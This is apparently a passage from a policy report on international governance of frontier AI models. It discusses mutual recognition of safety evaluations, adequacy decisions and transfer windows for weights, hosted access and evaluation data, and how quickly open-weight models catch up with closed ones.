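A short check after each update would be a reasonable compromise. B could rerun 30 of the 120 tasks, chosen at random, and start a full test if Heron completed 12 or more. If the tasks are independent, a model that still had a 25 per cent success rate would set off a false alarm about one time in 20. The check would miss about 23 per cent of jumps as large as Heron's, to a 45 per cent success rate. Running all 120 tasks, with the trigger at 42, would miss only about 1 per cent but take four times the work. A might accept the short check for an ordinary model and insist on the long one for a model already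 close to its limit.

All this depends on the developer reporting its updates, because A cannot see the weights on a foreign server. With an open-weight model, anyone can hash a downloaded file to confirm that it is the version B tested. But B's test result does not cover retrained copies.

### Objections

Critics could fairly worry that if every country must accept every other country's results, developers will take their models to the most lenient institute. MAD limits this risk by evaluating national programmes every ten years. That interval would be far too long for AI, since even an experienced institute can make serious mistakes, as Britain's did in July 2026. A network of ten members could manage yearly visits. If each visit needed three inspectors, each member would have to lend staff for about three trips a year.

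Repeat tests are also more useful in AI than in chemistry. Repeating a pesticide study by the same method mostly wastes money and animals' lives, but a second team attacking a model's safeguards may well find a way past them that the first team missed. An AI agreement should therefore adopt only part of MAD's rule against repeat tests. It could let a country rerun a random sample of tests, or any test for which it gives a reason. Otherwise a home government could use recognition as a substitute for access, by sending an ally its scores and arguing that the ally no longer needs the model. Britain would then lose the independent evidence it wants from early testing.

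Rivalry limits who can take part. It is hard to imagine American officials approving a model because a Chinese laboratory had passed it, or either country letting the other's inspectors into a laboratory that studies cyberattacks. This is a good reason not to wait for a worldwide system. MAD has worked for decades without China, and rivals need each other's certificates less when models are open-weight. British and American testers, for example, examined Kimi K3 without relying on a Chinese test.

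Even among allies, the agencies that do the testing may refuse to cooperate, as OSHA did. The US National Security Agency decides which models cross the government's threshold for hacking ability, and it is unlikely to let a foreign institute decide for it. The MAD approach would let the agency accept a foreign result as evidence and still make its own decision. Governments should bring such agencies into the negotiations early, since an agreement signed only by political leaders may achieve little.

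Secrecy is a harder problem for mutual inspection, because few foreigners could watch a classified American test. Close intelligence allies might send inspectors with security clearance. Inspectors from other countries could, without reading the test tasks, examine how a laboratory keeps records, controls internet access and prevents the tasks from leaking. That would show whether the laboratory is careful, but not whether its tests are good.

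Finally, AI may change too quickly for agreed test methods to remain useful. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Eight months later a model had reached 100 per cent. If governments spent two years agreeing on a set of tasks, the tasks would probably be too easy by the time they finished. Rules for laboratory practice last much longer. The OECD's current principles date from 1997 and still apply to new kinds of test because they cover how a study is conducted rather than what is tested. An AI agreement could fix the rules of practice for years and let a technical group replace the tasks every few months.

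### What to recognise first

Inspections of developers would be a good place to start. Under the revised EU-US agreement on medicines, each side recognises the other's factory inspections, but neither has to approve the medicines made there. The equivalent for AI would be an inspection of how a developer protects its weights, controls its tests and reports incidents. If British inspectors had examined a developer's London data centre, Canadian officials could accept their report instead of sending a team. The result would need regular renewal but would not expire with every model update.

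Governments could next recognise one another's tests of open-weight models on unclassified tasks. Everyone would have the same weights, and a country that doubted a result could check it without the developer's permission. The institutes in the network already have experience of this from their joint tests.

Mutual recognition of tests for hacking or biological weapons capabilities in closed-weight models should come later, and at first only between countries that already share secrets. Each agreement should cover a named version of the model, require notice of updates, and expire after a few months unless both sides renew it.

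## Where adequacy and transfer windows fit model access, and where they fail

An adequacy decision for models would go further than mutual recognition, because a government would approve a whole country in advance and let developers send models there without seeking permission each time. The US list of 18 approved places was a rough attempt at this for weights. A similar list for hosted access would have helped in June 2026, when the US order applied the same restrictions to a bank in Toronto as to a hostile intelligence service.

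Adequacy suits personal data because its five assumptions are roughly true of such data in Europe. They are less true of frontier models, and which ones fail depends on what crosses the border.

### Five assumptions behind adequacy

| Assumption | Personal data | Weights deployed abroad | Hosted access | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the flow has an effect | Mostly | Only for later models | Yes | Only for new data |
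| National law is the main safeguard | Yes | No, site security matters more | No, the provider's controls matter more | Mostly, if a government holds it |
| Victims can recognise the harm and complain | Often | Rarely | Rarely, though cut-off users can | Developers sometimes can |
| A finding stays accurate for years | Usually | No | No, but it is easy to revise | Depends on the kind |
| Somebody can review the decision | Yes, EU courts | Hardly, in the US or China | Hardly, in the US | Seldom |

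Stopping transfers works for personal data because new data keeps arriving. Suppose a Paris retailer sends a partner in Tokyo a million customer records a month. If it stops after a year, the partner keeps the 12 million records it has, but the next year's 12 million stay in France. The weights of Heron, the hypothetical closed-weight model, would all arrive on the first day, so stopping a year later would protect only Heron's successors. Hosted access is the easiest to stop because foreign users never hold a copy of the weights.

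National law is a good safeguard when the recipient is likely to obey it, as most payroll firms handling personal data are. The people who want to steal model weights are mainly spies and criminals, so encryption and a guarded server room protect a copy better than a statute does. The law still matters in one respect, because a host government with wide powers can order a data centre to hand over the weights. With hosted access, the provider's own monitoring is the main safeguard, wherever the user lives. National law protects evaluation data more as it does personal data, since the recipient is often a public institute whose staff must obey secrecy laws.

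Max Schrems could complain about Facebook because the data was about him. A patient whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack can't tell whether the attackers used a stolen copy of Heron, a downloaded model or no AI at all. Those who lose access, such as Legion LegalTech, can complain more easily. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore hear mostly about excessive restriction, and would have to look for excessive access itself through inspections and incident reports.

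The European Commission can leave up to four years between reviews of an adequacy decision partly because personal data, such as payroll files, stays about as sensitive from one year to the next. Model capabilities change much faster. If models' hacking abilities kept doubling every four months, the rate Britain's AISI estimated in April 2026, a country approved for this year's models would be receiving models eight times as capable by that measure a year later, without another review.

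The lack of judicial review of export licensing is a legal choice and has little to do with the technology. European judges have twice annulled the Commission's adequacy decisions on the United States, whereas US export law bars most court challenges and China does not publish its licensing decisions. Either country could allow appeals, but judges would need a way to examine classified evidence.

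### A country approved, then suspended

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the EU approves transfers of personal data to an invented country, Norland, and the United States approves transfers of models to it. That December, Norland's parliament lets its intelligence service seize anything stored in a data centre. Both approvals end on 1 January 2028.

Most of the personal data sent during the year stays in Norland. The earlier transfers remain lawful, though a regulator might order some companies to bring data back, as Ireland's regulator ordered Meta to do. Norland's spies may read the old records, but they will not get new ones, and the old ones slowly go out of date as people move house and change jobs.

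What happens to Heron's weights depends on who runs the servers. If the developer runs them, it can delete its copy the same day, but it can't be sure that nobody copied the weights first. If a Norland bank runs Heron inside a sealed environment and the developer holds the decryption key, the developer can refuse to release the key the next time the machine restarts. That makes the encrypted file useless, unless the weights have already leaked from the environment. If the bank has an unencrypted copy, it can promise to delete it, but the new law might forbid the bank to disclose that the intelligence service already has a copy.

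The developer can end hosted access in minutes and check its logs for suspicious activity, but it can't take back the answers its model has given, or an imitation model trained on them. Norland's hospitals would also lose a tool they use every day, because of a surveillance law they had no part in making.

Norland's testing institute has all five kinds of evaluation data. The Americans can write new test tasks, at some expense, and can repair a hosted model's weaknesses if they act before Norland exploits them. They cannot make the elicitation methods and transcripts secret again. The scores were probably already public.

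If Heron crossed the border on the first day, it would be at least a year old by the time of the suspension. The damage from a stolen copy would depend on whether anyone could already download an equally good model.

### How fast open-weight models catch up

Adequacy decisions take a long time. The Commission needed nine months to replace Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield, almost three years to replace Privacy Shield, and six months to approve transfers to Britain, whose law had barely changed. Negotiation took up much of this time, but an agreement about models would also need negotiation.

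Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models on its own set of tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It also published a separate estimate for hacking on 16 October 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first public closed model with the same score.

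| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 2 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on a simulated attack with many steps it did worse than a second-tier model released seven months earlier. Sources also disagree on the trend. AISI put the hacking gap at six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its estimates the gap has narrowed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI sees Chinese models falling further behind American ones,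 while an independent index shows a fairly constant gap. The article suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Even CAISI's longest estimate of the lag is shorter than the nine months that Privacy Shield took. Suppose Heron launches on 1 January and the US government starts assessing Norland for Heron alone. If the assessment also takes nine months, Norland gets its approval on 1 October. A free model will already have matched Heron on 1 September if the lag is eight months, or on 1 May if it is four. A government that wants to use adequacy for models must therefore approve countries before the models exist, and let one finding cover many models. Adequacy already works this way for personal data, but it brings back the problem that later models may be far more dangerous than the ones the government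 had in mind.

By the same arithmetic, the suspension of Norland is more alarming for new models than for old ones. If Heron launched on the day of the approval, open models would have matched it four to eight months before the suspension, so a stolen copy would add little to what attackers could already download. A successor that arrived in Norland in December would be a much greater loss, and officials should try to recover it first. This assumes that developers keep publishing their best weights, and China's draft export rules would make it easier for Beijing to stop them.

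### Four kinds of transfer window

Governments use transfer windows for at least four purposes, and a window that works for one can be useless or dangerous for another.

A grace period lets existing users continue while they find a replacement. It works only if the harm grows slowly, the end date is fixed, and the provider knows who its existing users are. European companies usually meet the last condition because they have contracts with the recipients of their data. Anthropic did not meet it in June 2026 because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that wants grace periods for its customers would have to verify their identities in advance, which would take away some of their privacy.

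Another kind of window lets people finish transfers that have already begun. The US chip rule of November 2026 gives shipments in transit 30 days to arrive, which is reasonable for goods sent by sea. But Heron's weights can cross a gigabit connection in under five hours, so someone could send about 160 copies in 30 days, including many that nobody had planned before the rule appeared. For weights, the window should let companies finish building a secure site, but the transfer itself should wait. This kind of window suits evaluations better, because a foreign tester halfway through a three-week test has already seen the tasks, and stopping would waste the work.

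China's interim registration scheme gives officials information before they write the final rules. This works only if companies know what to register and officials protect the trade secrets they collect. Registration alone does not reduce the risk from weights, since it may only record what has just left the country. A short wait between registration and transfer would help. The Chinese developer Z.ai has already accepted such a delay voluntarily, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

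Those partners also had a head start, the fourth kind of window, which gives some recipients access before others. It only works if they can use the time to protect everyone else. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but fixes also have to reach users within that time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks after Mozilla published them but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A head start should therefore last until most users have installed the fix, or the publisher should keep the fix secret until the update is ready.

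### A combined design

An adequacy decision answers several questions at once, and a system for models would do better to separate them.

For weights, a developer would need both a country finding and a security check of the site. The country finding would cover what only a government can control, such as its powers to seize weights, its willingness to prosecute thieves and its rules on passing copies to other countries. Officials would publish their reasons so that a rejected country would know what to change. The US never published reasons for its list. The finding would apply only to models below a set limit, such as a certain level of hacking ability, and a stronger model would require a new decision.

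Inspectors would then check each site's staff, building, limits on outgoing data and sealed hardware. The developer would keep the decryption keys and renew them periodically, for example every 30 days, so that access would end unless someone decided to continue it. Inspectors would judge a Swiss bank's data centre in London on its security, regardless of where the bank had its head office. A company in an unassessed country could apply under stricter site conditions, much as European exporters use standard contractual clauses where there is no adequacy decision. It could not do so if that country's government could seize the weights.

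Hosted access would stay open by default, and only the most dangerous models or versions with reduced safeguards would need approval. The home government could withdraw approval from a country with 30 days' notice, during which verified customers would keep their service but the developer would refuse new ones. In an emergency the government could cut off access immediately, but the order would expire after two weeks unless officials renewed it and gave their reasons. According to National Law Review, President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could cut off access overnight, that power would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products. Notice periods would partly address his concern, and would do so better than a promise never to cut off access, which few foreign customers would believe.

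The five kinds of evaluation data need separate terms:

- Test tasks should go only to institutes that agree to keep them away from developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISI, which now has a new name and the initials CAISSI. Scale made sure that no model had seen the questions.
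- General testing software can be public, but elicitation methods for weapons or hacking should stay among governments with secrecy agreements.
- Foreign testers could read transcripts on the sender's computers and take away notes instead of copies.
- Scores could go to every approved government before launch, with an agreed date for publication.
- Details of a weakness should go first to whoever can repair it. Country approval is a poor guide here, since a hospital in an unapproved country may be running the faulty software.

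Open-weight models do not fit into a system of country findings because, once published, they are available in approved and unapproved countries alike. Any decision has to be made before release. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open up a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. This would be compatible with the rest of the design, but it requires a judgement about the model rather than the country.

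### Objections

Smaller countries may distrust a system in which the United States or China assesses them. National Law Review reports that those two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI development, so a country they rejected would have few other suppliers. Officials could also favour friendly governments and cite security as the reason. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to notice and an independent appeal would make it harder, but a superpower is unlikely to accept a foreign court's ruling on who gets its most powerful models. This serious weakness is a reason to keep country findings narrow and leave as much as possible to site checks, which are harder for officials to manipulate.

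Another worry is that restrictions drive users to less governed models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose a monitored service and have no governed alternative will turn to offshore providers, smuggled chips or models on their own machines. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Events after the June order fit this argument. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised borderless access, and that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day after that. Neither can have built its model in response to the order, but both releases gave an alternative to users who had lost access.

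This is a good argument against sudden bans on hosted access, but a weaker one against controls on weights. A company refused Heron's weights can still use Heron through an API, where the developer can watch for misuse. Gomes accepts that monitored, subsidised services would keep more people within reach of oversight, although determined evaders would leave anyway. Gomes prefers to let weights circulate and build checks into the chips that run them. That might work eventually, but replacing the ordinary chips already in use would take years.

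The Manhattan Institute suggests a governed alternative for people who do need weights. American developers would get some protection from competition law so they could cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Users would then have less reason to choose a Chinese model that nobody in their own country had tested. However, developers might be unwilling to publish models good enough to compete with it.

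Finally, controls on closed models are useful even if a free equivalent of Heron will appear within months, because defenders can use those months to repair their systems. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Some critics may conclude that publication is the only workable one, since inspecting data centres and approving countries might only delay access.

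A single government would also struggle to control the publication of model weights. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that export controls on open-source models would be porous and could disrupt innovation. An American rule would not stop Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open-weight models, and it might violate the First Amendment.

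Hardware is another point of control, because most people who download the largest models can't run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software foundation Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3, and that open models small enough for a single server perform noticeably worse. Most users therefore reach the largest models through hosting companies, which governments can regulate. In the summer, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Requiring hosts to verify customers and watch for misuse would probably achieve more, because heavy liability could lead American hosts to drop the models and their customers to move to hosts abroad.
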